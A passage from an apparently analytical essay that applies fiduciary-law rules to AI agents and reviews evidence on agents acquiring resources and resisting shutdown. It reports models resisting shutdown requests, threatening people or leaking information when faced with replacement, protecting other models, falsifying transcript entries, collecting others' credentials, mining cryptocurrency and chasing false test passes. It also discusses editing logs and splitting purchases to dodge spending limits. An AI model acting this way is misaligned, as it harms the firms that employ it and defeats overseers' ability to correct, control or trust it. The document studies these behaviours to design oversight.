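
But unclear instructions don't fully explain the resistance. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, an earlier account of the Palisade experiments, reports that clearer prompts reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but didn't end it. The strictest prompt said that allowing the shutdown should take priority over literally any other instruction. Prompt wording still mattered in the larger study, sometimes unexpectedly. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than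 when it was in the user's message.

Even persistent resistance to shutdown doesn't show that a model wants to survive. The model may resist only because being switched off would stop it from finishing its current task. Or training may have given it a general tendency to preserve itself, even when it has no task to finish. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to remove the task and see whether the resistance continues.

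Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) come close to doing this in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted a request to stop into recorded sessions of software work and recorded how the agent responded. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, with six kinds of request and ten positions in each session, for a total of 63,000 trials. The agent could check a digital signature to find out whether a request really came from its operator.

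The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and 3.6% on another coding test, Terminal-Bench 2. The rate was 1.4% in conversations recorded from real developers' work. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings, while a smaller model, Qwen 3.8 27B, reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.

One of the six requests told the agent that the team had cancelled its task and wouldn't use its work. Agents resisted this request least in all three collections. In the developers' conversations, the resistance rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a direct order to stop. If the agents had cared about staying on for its own sake, cancelling the task should have made little difference. The rates are so low that this evidence is only suggestive.

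The agents' stated reasons mostly support the same conclusion. Depending on the collection, agents said the task came first in 12% to 26% of noncompliant responses, and said the work was nearly finished in 5% to 14%. In one case, the model Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine but still asked to postpone it, because it had completed a repair and not yet submitted it. Agents called the request suspicious in 8% to 39% of noncompliant responses. None of the named reasons was a wish to keep existing, although 8% to 17% of the responses fell into a mixed category, and about half of those on SWE-bench Verified gave no reason.

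Suspicion of a request to stop can be sensible. A firm wouldn't want its payments agent to shut down because a stranger had put such a request in an invoice. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Fable 5's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from zero to 23%. But when they hid false requests to stop in the files that agents read, Fable 5 obeyed only one of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26.

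Other research offers more support for self-preservation. *Existential Indifference* describes a test that Matteo Migliarini and colleagues devised in 2026. They ask a model whether a software upgrade should replace an existing system, and tell it either that it is the existing system or that it is the proposed replacement. A biased model invents switching costs when it is the existing system and dismisses the same costs when it is the replacement. This is close to a conflict of interest in Michael Davis's sense, because the model's role distorts its judgement. But the model only writes an opinion, and it may be imitating how people argue when they want to keep or get a job.

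Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested models in fictional companies where they faced explicit threats of replacement. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that some models threatened people or leaked information, and that the models' behaviour also depended on cues about whether they were in a test. An AI agent might resist replacement to survive, or because its replacement would abandon the goal it was pursuing.

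Some models also protect other models. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models did this more often when they knew of other models in the scenario. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human concern for others, or might be generally averse to harming other agents. An AI agent that keeps another agent running may be acting against its principal's wishes without gaining anything itself.

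### Can an agent's stated reasons be trusted?

Much of this evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning, which may not accurately reflect why they acted. An agent that says it took credits to protect a service could have learned to give that kind of explanation because it sounds good. Experiments that change the conditions are more reliable because researchers can observe what an agent does when a resource stops being useful, without relying on its explanation.

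The tests may influence behaviour. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that a model suspected a test in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, but a model could suspect one without mentioning it. ExploitGym and AISI's challenge were openly tests of skill with a definite condition for success, so it is unsurprising that agents pursued success in them. An AI agent that runs a firm's online shop isn't scored in this way, though it probably has a sales dashboard. Biyani and colleagues point out that tests of compliance with shutdown requests can't detect an agent that persuades its operator never to make the request, and that they examine only goals given in the agent's instructions. An agent might resist more if it acquired the goal in training.

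Few outsiders have investigated the real incidents. ROME's developers investigated their own model, and AISI investigated its own test, although it intends to work with METR on an independent review. The Hugging Face investigation was independent, but OpenAI set its dates and could remove confidential information. Wijk and colleagues reviewed some 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Wijk and colleagues worried that this model, which had taken part in the attack with others, might describe the agents too charitably. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries agents had falsified, apparently as small trials.

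The investigation also did not cover how training had produced this behaviour. METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced an agent's misconduct. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation might take weeks or months.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the agents acquired or protected | Who owned it | Goal that fits best | Did they displace the principal's interest? | Other explanations |
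|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Computing, which it used for mining | Its developers or their cloud provider | Unclear | Yes | Imitation, or chance behaviour in training |
| OpenAI's agents | Access, records and help from other agents | Hugging Face and other outsiders | A score, for themselves or others | Yes | Impossible tasks, training to collaborate |
| AISI's agents | Accounts, false identities and attempted influence | Mostly nobody, since the online platforms controlled the accounts | The task | Yes | Faulty instructions, or a belief that the people were fictional |
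| Simulated office tasks | Credits, quotas and running time | The imaginary firm | The task | Yes, when they broke its policy | Vague rules, or habits of a few models |
| Shutdown tests | Their own operation | Whoever ran them | Mostly the task | Yes, if the request was genuine | Conflicting instructions, suspected forgery |

The evidence is strongest that agents acquired resources and power to complete their assigned tasks, because researchers tested this explanation by removing the task-related reason. The agents nearly stopped using a permitted shortcut when it no longer helped, and they resisted shutdown least when their task had been cancelled. These results don't show that the agents' principals benefited. A firm may want its service to stay online but still object if an agent takes money from another team's budget to keep it running.

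There is also good evidence that some agents acquire resources to score well on a test, but it comes mainly from one incident in which one company's models faced many impossible problems. In a test, seeking a score can be hard to distinguish from doing the task, since the task is to pass. The two differ if the principal would reject the result on learning how the agent obtained it, as OpenAI surely would have. The agents' gain was also the least like the firm's gain from useful computing, because a false pass is useless to a company that wants an accurate measurement.

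The evidence that AI agents seek resources to keep themselves running is much weaker. Models have defended themselves in some constructed scenarios, and the test with reversed roles suggests a bias that clearer instructions might not remove. But in most of the shutdown experiments, agents with unfinished work were trying to finish it, and some of OpenAI's agents gave up the chance to keep running.

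ROME's mining doesn't fit any of the three goals. It did nothing for the model's tasks, and nobody has shown that it improved the model's score or helped to keep it running. This case looks the most like an employee stealing from her employer, but it also has the least evidence of a motive.

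## Which legal rule best fits an AI agent's acquisitions?

The AI agents in these incidents mostly gained access and computing power to finish a task or pass a test, and nobody has established why ROME mined cryptocurrency. A firm that had to prove greed before objecting would rarely succeed. Private law has several ways to control how agents use entrusted power, and they differ in what a claimant has to prove.

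| Rule | What an AI agent may not do | What the firm must show |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict rule | Anything from which it gains, without the firm's informed consent | That the agent gained or stood to gain |
| Express-grant list | Any act of a named kind, such as borrowing or obtaining credentials, without specific permission | That the act was on the list and nobody had permitted it |
| Purpose rule | Use a power for a purpose other than the one for which the firm gave it | What the power was for, and why the agent used it |
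| After-the-fact review | Anything that fails to serve the firm | That the act was bad for the firm |

An AI agent isn't a fiduciary in law, so these would be rules that firms adopt for their own systems or that developers train their models to follow.

### The conflict rule

Under the conflict rule, whether a step is covered depends on what counts as a gain. If only ownership counts, the rule covers none of the four steps in the invented case, because the agent gained title to nothing. If welfare counts, nobody can say whether it covers any of them. If leverage counts, it probably covers all four, along with much of the agent's ordinary work. An agent that learns which suppliers deliver late, or builds a list of the firm's best customers, is better able to raise sales and also harder to replace. If the agent took 300 such steps a month and a manager spent five minutes on each request for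 consent, the manager would spend 25 hours a month on them, mostly approving steps that nobody would refuse.

The consent also has to be informed, which is difficult if the agent can't report what is swaying its judgement.

*Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (Langbein, 2005) describes the strictest version of the rule, which American courts apply to trustees who deal with the property they manage. The beneficiaries, for whom the trustee manages the property, can have a court cancel such a deal even if the price was fair and the trustee was honest. Lawyers call this the "no further inquiry" rule because the judge doesn't ask whether the deal was good. An Ohio court explained in 1875 that judges strike down these deals "not because there is fraud, but because there may be fraud".

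In *Trusting Trustees*, Leslie (2005) values strict rules partly because they are easy to apply. If a trustee bought trust property, or sold his own property to the trust, he has breached his duty, and nobody has to prove a loss. The person who sets up the trust doesn't have to imagine every way a trustee might profit and write a clause against each one.

But those breaches are easy to recognise because the trustee is on both sides of the deal. An AI agent never buys anything from its firm, so the firm has no equally simple sign to look for. To get a rule as clear as the one Leslie describes, the firm would have to list the kinds of act it objects to, and that would be an express-grant list.

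### Should a good result be a defence?

Langbein thinks the "no further inquiry" rule does more harm than good. He would let a trustee defend a conflicted deal by proving that he entered into it prudently and in the beneficiaries' best interest. The court would still presume the deal improper until the trustee proved otherwise.

Langbein's examples include *In re Will of Gleeson*, an Illinois case from 1955. A farmer named Colbrook had rented land for two years when its owner died, fifteen days before the planting season, and he became the trustee of her estate. He renewed his own lease for a year, saying that good tenants were hard to find at short notice. The court made him hand over his profit from the crop, although he had told two of the beneficiaries about the renewal and the trust had lost nothing. On Langbein's reading, the rule required Colbrook to let the land go unused.

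*In re Kilmer's Will*, a New York case from 1946, involved an executor named Ely. He and his fellow executors had to sell a commercial property to pay estate taxes. An investor had made a good offer, but Ely thought the Woolworth company would pay more. His colleagues agreed to wait on the condition that he buy the property himself, at the investor's price, if both buyers dropped out. Both did, and Ely had to buy it. Some years later, several beneficiaries had the sale set aside. The judge accepted that the price had been fair and everyone had acted in good faith, but he feared that less reputable executors would copy the arrangement.

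A strict rule could similarly stop an AI agent from being helpful. Suppose a successful campaign is about to crash the firm's online shop on a Sunday night, when no manager is available. If renting another server counts as a gain to the agent, the agent would have to let the shop crash.

Langbein traces the strict rule to the poor procedures of the English Court of Chancery around 1800. The court took most of its evidence as written answers to questions lawyers had drafted in advance, and nobody cross-examined witnesses in front of a judge. Lord Eldon, who ran the court, thought no court could discover the truth about most of these transactions. Modern judges can order people to produce documents and can hear them answer questions. Professional trustees also keep detailed records and must tell beneficiaries much more than they once did. So Langbein considers the old fear of concealment largely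 out of date.

He also points out that the law tolerates similar conflicts. A dentist who diagnoses a bad tooth profits from the crown he recommends. Lawmakers could require a different dentist to fit it, but patients would then pay for two examinations. Lawmakers instead allow the conflict and punish those who abuse it. In 1992, for example, undercover investigators found employees at Sears Auto Centers selling customers unnecessary repairs, and the company set aside $27 million after tax to settle the resulting claims.

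Leslie is much less confident that anyone will discover the abuse. A company's share price and the people who follow it put pressure on its managers, and regulators can have the worst of them prosecuted. Trust beneficiaries get little of this help, and unlike shareholders, they usually can't sell their interest and leave. Leslie thinks only conscience and the threat of a lawsuit restrain a trustee, and the people who would have to sue are badly placed to notice what he is doing. She also fears that looser rules would weaken the social norm against trustees profiting from their position. If trustees believe that others routinely do so, more of them will calculate whether they can get away with it.

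She replied to Langbein in *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule* (2005), arguing that conflicted deals are too hard to monitor for his defence to be safe. But she also cited cases in which judges had declined to enforce the rule against amateur trustees, which suggests that the rule could be stricter for some kinds of fiduciary than for others.

### Monitoring an agent whose motives nobody can read

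Some of Langbein's reasons apply even better to AI agents than to trustees. A firm can record every command its agent runs and every payment it makes. It can also judge many acts from those records without knowing the agent's motives, since the defence he proposes mainly concerns whether the deal was prudent and good for the beneficiaries. In the invented case, managers could compare the price of the $20,000 computing reservation with other providers' prices and check how much of the computing the campaigns used.

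His other safeguards are much weaker for an AI agent, which can't reliably explain its decisions and doesn't fear penalties. Leslie's two restraints are weak too, because nobody can sue the agent and any scruples it has depend on its training.

Galoob and Leib argue in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out* that loyalty depends partly on how a fiduciary deliberates. On that view, a firm that can see only what its AI agent does may never know whether the agent is loyal, though it can still find out whether a particular purchase was worth the money.

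This is possible only while the records are reliable. In 1747, Lord Hardwicke worried that a trustee had the power to conceal his own fraud. An AI agent with administrator rights over a payment system might be able to edit the logs of its payments. This is a realistic concern, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their own transcripts during the July incident.

Langbein's argument is therefore stronger for the computing reservation, because managers can examine it and partly undo it. Leslie's is stronger for the administrator rights and the payment arrangement, because both make it harder for the firm to check or correct what the agent does next. Langbein himself accepts flat bans on some conflicts that create perverse incentives and are hard to detect and deter, such as an athlete betting on her own team's performance. He also thinks trustees give up very little by avoiding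 some conflicts, because they can invest in anything except the trust's assets. Similarly, an AI agent that can pay suppliers with a limited permission gives up almost nothing by leaving the administrator rights alone.

After-the-fact review has the big advantage of not interrupting anything. But if managers discover after six months that they dislike the payment arrangement, they already face most of the cost of replacing the agent. A good outcome can also mislead them. If sales have risen, they may conclude that the administrator rights did no harm, although the agent could still misuse those rights later.

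Part of Langbein's proposal would help with the timing. Trustees can already ask a court to approve a conflicted deal in advance. If a trustee could prudently have asked but didn't, Langbein would make him pay the reasonable legal costs of a beneficiary who challenges the deal. An AI agent can't pay costs, but a firm could have a policy of reversing any major acquisition the agent made without asking when it had time to ask.

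### Powers given for a purpose

Company law allows directors to use a power only for the purpose for which they have it. Directors can breach this rule even if they gain nothing and the company loses nothing.

In *Smith (Howard) Ltd v Ampol Petroleum Ltd* (1974), an Australian appeal to the Privy Council, two companies that together held 55% of the shares in R. W. Miller opposed a takeover bid by Howard Smith. Miller needed capital, and its directors had the power to issue shares. They issued enough new shares to Howard Smith to make the two companies minority shareholders. The directors gained no personal advantage, but the Privy Council still held the share issue invalid because its main purpose was to change who held the majority.

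In *Ex parte Glossop; Re a Company (No 00370 or 1987)*, a later case about unpaid dividends, Mr Justice Harman said that a court can overturn a decision even if the directors had no motive of personal gain and honestly believed they were acting in the company's best interests. He counted staying in office as a personal gain, so a board's leverage over its own position would count as one too, but nobody needs to prove such a gain to have the decision overturned.

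In *Eclairs Group Ltd (Appellant) v JKX Oil & Gas plc (Respondent)* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered a board's power to suspend shareholders' voting rights. JKX's internal rules let its board do this when shareholders failed to answer questions about who had an interest in their shares. The board feared a "corporate raid", in which minority shareholders try to get effective control of a company without paying a proper price for it, and it suspended the votes of two shareholders before an annual meeting. According to the UKSC Blog's *New judgment* (2015), the board could use the power only to make the shareholders answer or to sanction them for not answering. The suspensions were invalid because the board had wanted to influence the result of the meeting. Rebecca Davis notes in *Case Comment* (2016) that the Court of Appeal had thought the rule that powers must be used for their proper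 purpose made no difference to such suspensions.

The rule has an advantage for AI agents because it doesn't depend on ownership. Lord Sumption noted in *Eclairs* that a company director, unlike a trustee, has no title to the assets he manages. The law still treats the director as a trustee of his powers. A firm could treat an AI agent's access to the firm's bank account the same way.

Suppose the firm gave its agent this access to pay suppliers. If the agent closed the other payment routes to make itself hard to replace, it used the access for the wrong purpose, whether or not it benefited. If it closed them because the firm kept paying the same invoices twice, it complied with the purpose rule. But the firm depends on the agent equally in both cases, so the rule can allow a dangerous arrangement that began innocently.

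The instruction "grow online sales" is also a problem because almost any acquisition could serve such a broad purpose. A firm would do better to specify the purpose of each power when it grants it, for example by providing one payment card for advertising and one login for refunds.

Proof is the hardest part. Osborne Clarke's *UK Supreme Court rules on the duty of directors to exercise powers* (2015), a law firm's summary of *Eclairs*, quotes the court's description of the test as "necessarily subjective", since it concerns the directors' state of mind. Nobody can yet reliably read an AI agent's state of mind, if it has one.

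Judges have a partial way around this difficulty even with people. In the Howard Smith case, Lord Wilberforce said that a court may examine how pressing the directors' stated need was. If the need was slight, the court has reason to doubt that meeting it was their real purpose. Similarly, a firm could check whether a more limited permission was available when its agent requested administrator rights, or how much of the computing power it had reserved the agent used in the following month.

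A firm can also rerun an agent's decision, which no court can do with a board of directors. Lord Sumption suggested in *Eclairs* that, where directors had mixed purposes, a decision should be set aside if they would not have made it but for the improper one. Most of his colleagues left this question open. Suppose the agent says it needed administrator rights because its limited permission didn't cover overseas suppliers. The firm could give a copy of the agent the same task 50 times, with a limited permission that does cover them. The stated reason is probably the real one if the copy takes administrator rights in 2 of the runs, and probably isn't if it takes them in 40. The firm then wouldn't have to rely on the agent's account of itself, though the copy might behave differently if it suspects a test, and many decisions aren't worth 50 reruns.

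### A list of acts

With an express-grant list, no one has to determine why an agent started a subordinate agent, only whether it had permission to. A firm can also build much of the list into its software, so that the payment system rejects a request for wider access until a manager approves it.

Borrowing money, obtaining credentials and starting subordinate agents are fairly easy to identify. "Making itself hard to replace" is harder to identify because it describes a result that many acts can produce. The list should therefore name specific acts that somebody can check for, such as keeping the only copy of a key, closing a payment route that employees use or storing records where no employee can read them.

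The argument for including these acts is that they affect the firm's control, and it would hold even if the agent gained nothing. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act similarly restricts delegation, even though delegation need not benefit anyone financially.

A list still leaves gaps. An agent that needs permission to spend more than $2,000 could make ten purchases of $1,900. Or it could persuade an employee to argue against replacing it, a form of influence few people would think to list. The agent could also misuse a power the firm did grant, as Dominick did in *Ferrara*.

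| | Conflict rule | Express-grant list | Purpose rule | After-the-fact review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserving $20,000 of computing | Covered if leverage counts as a gain | Covered if the list includes a spending limit | Allowed if the agent wanted it for sales | Works fairly well, since the firm can recover some of the money |
| Taking administrator rights | Covered if leverage counts | Covered | Depends on why the agent took them | May reveal nothing until the agent misuses them |
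| Starting ten subordinate agents | Covered if leverage counts | Covered, at least if they can spend or sign | Allowed if the agent wanted them for sales | Works, but there are ten more logs to read |
| Becoming the only way to pay suppliers | Covered if leverage counts | Covered if the list names the closing of other routes | A breach if the aim was to prevent replacement | Comes after the firm is already dependent |
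| Interruptions to work | Very many, if leverage counts | Some | None at the time | None at the time |

The list fits the last three steps best, because a firm needs to decide about them before they happen. The purpose rule and later review suit ordinary purchases better, including most purchases of computing, because mistakes there are easier to correct.

### What AI developers have written

Developers have their own written rules about what models may acquire. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the versions published in late 2025, a model must not treat gathering computing power, data or credentials, preserving itself, or avoiding shutdown as a goal in itself. Because this rule concerns why a model acquires things, it would not obviously stop the agent in the invented case, which gathered things in order to sell more.

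The Model Spec also covers agents that work for long periods without supervision. OpenAI wants such an agent to act within a scope that its principal has agreed to. The scope should define which subgoals the agent may pursue, which side effects (such as spending) are acceptable, and when the agent must stop and ask. It requires the principal's approval, and a firm could use it to create its own express-grant list.

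The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude also emphasises approval. Claude should not seek or keep power in unauthorised ways, or take high-stakes actions on its own that its principals have forbidden or would forbid if asked. The "would forbid" test helps with acts that nobody thought to list, but it relies on Claude to predict its principals' answer. An agent that underestimates how much a firm cares about its payment system could take the administrator rights while believing in good faith that it was complying.

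Anthropic also hopes Claude will be willing to refuse power it shouldn't be given. This goes further than most private law, where an agent may usually accept whatever powers a well-informed principal grants.

Neither company requires proof that the model benefited. OpenAI's ban on gathering resources comes closest to a rule about self-benefit, but it depends on what the model is pursuing and would apply even if the resources didn't benefit the model. A written rule also doesn't guarantee compliance, since OpenAI's agents still collected other people's credentials in July 2026.

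### Can a list be complete without stopping useful work?

Nobody can foresee everything an AI agent might do, so any list will have gaps. A longer list would have fewer gaps, but managers would then spend their days answering requests. Changing the list's length can't fully solve both problems.

The gaps are less serious if the firm doesn't treat the list as permission for everything else. Leslie argues that fiduciary duties exist because people can't anticipate all the ways an agent might fail them. A general rule about purpose can likewise cover failures by an AI agent that the firm didn't anticipate. If the agent splits a $19,000 purchase into ten small ones to avoid a limit, it has used its spending power for something the firm never intended, even if each purchase is within the limit. The firm can then add a limit on total monthly spending to the list.

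To decide what belongs on the list, a firm can compare the cost of asking with the loss it might prevent. Asking is worthwhile when

> p × L > c

where p is the chance that the firm would refuse, L is the loss that it couldn't recover by reversing the act later, and c is the cost of asking, including any delay. Suppose the firm would refuse 5% of requests and each one costs $20 of somebody's time. The agent should ask whenever the unrecoverable loss would exceed $400.

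The agent needn't ask before buying a $12 web address. It should ask before taking administrator rights, because the hypothetical firm would have to spend $18,000 to recover them and reconnect its suppliers, which makes the expected loss from taking them without permission $900. If the firm could resell only half of the $20,000 computing reservation, the expected loss is $500, so the list should also include a spending limit.

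By the same calculation, the agent should be able to rescue the shop on Sunday night. Suppose renting a server for a day costs $500, and the shop would lose $2,000 in sales while the agent waited for an answer. The expected loss from renting the server is only $25. The firm could let its agent take temporary measures in an emergency, as Colbrook did with his one-year lease, provided the agent reports them on Monday morning. The firm should probably not extend this exception to administrator rights, which are much harder to take back.

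Firms can also give some permissions in advance. A firm might let the agent start up to three subordinate agents that write product descriptions and can't spend money. The agent would then need to ask only before starting a fourth, or one that could sign contracts.

These estimates will often be rough, and p is especially hard to guess for a new model. But managers already make similar judgements when they decide how much an employee can spend without approval.

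### What if firms approve everything?

A busy user may well tick a box marked "allow all actions" when setting up an AI agent. If that counts as an express grant, the list of powers that require one would not protect that user.

Trust lawyers have seen the same problem with clauses that excuse trustees from their duties. Leslie expects professional trustees to put such clauses in the documents they offer, and she thinks the people who sign are unlikely to understand their effect. She thinks courts should generally enforce narrow waivers but not routinely enforce broad ones. A narrow clause might protect a trustee who is also a director of a small company if he buys the company's shares on its behalf. She objects to a clause that lets a trustee buy any asset that pays him a commission. Baron (1998), in *Self-Dealing Trustees and the Exoneration Clause*, finds that a clause must permit self-dealing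 explicitly, and that a general power to manage the trust isn't enough.

A firm could apply this test to its own permissions. "May launch up to three subordinate agents for product pages until the end of March" would count as an express grant. "May take any action it considers useful" would let the agent do ordinary work but wouldn't authorise anything on the list. The software could enforce this by not offering a box that approves everything at once.

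Langbein and Leslie also disagree about how much help people get when they sign. Langbein relies on the client's own lawyer to warn her about a risky clause. Leslie fears the lawyer may want to please a large trustee company that could send him work. A consultant who installs AI agents for small firms could have a similar reason to say little about the risks of the product he recommends.

Separate permissions can also fail. If the agent sends 40 requests a day, a manager will soon approve them without reading them, which is no better than ticking the box. If it sends two a week, she has a reasonable chance of noticing that one would close the only other way to pay suppliers. This is another reason to keep the list short. The firm could also require a second person's approval for the few acts that would be hardest to undo, and that person might ask why the agent needs to do them.

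Some principals will knowingly grant an agent broad authority. The owner of a small shop may prefer the risk of an overreaching agent to doing the paperwork herself, and if she alone would bear the loss, there isn't much reason to stop her. Her choice is harder to defend when the agent also holds her customers' card details, because the customers haven't agreed to that risk.
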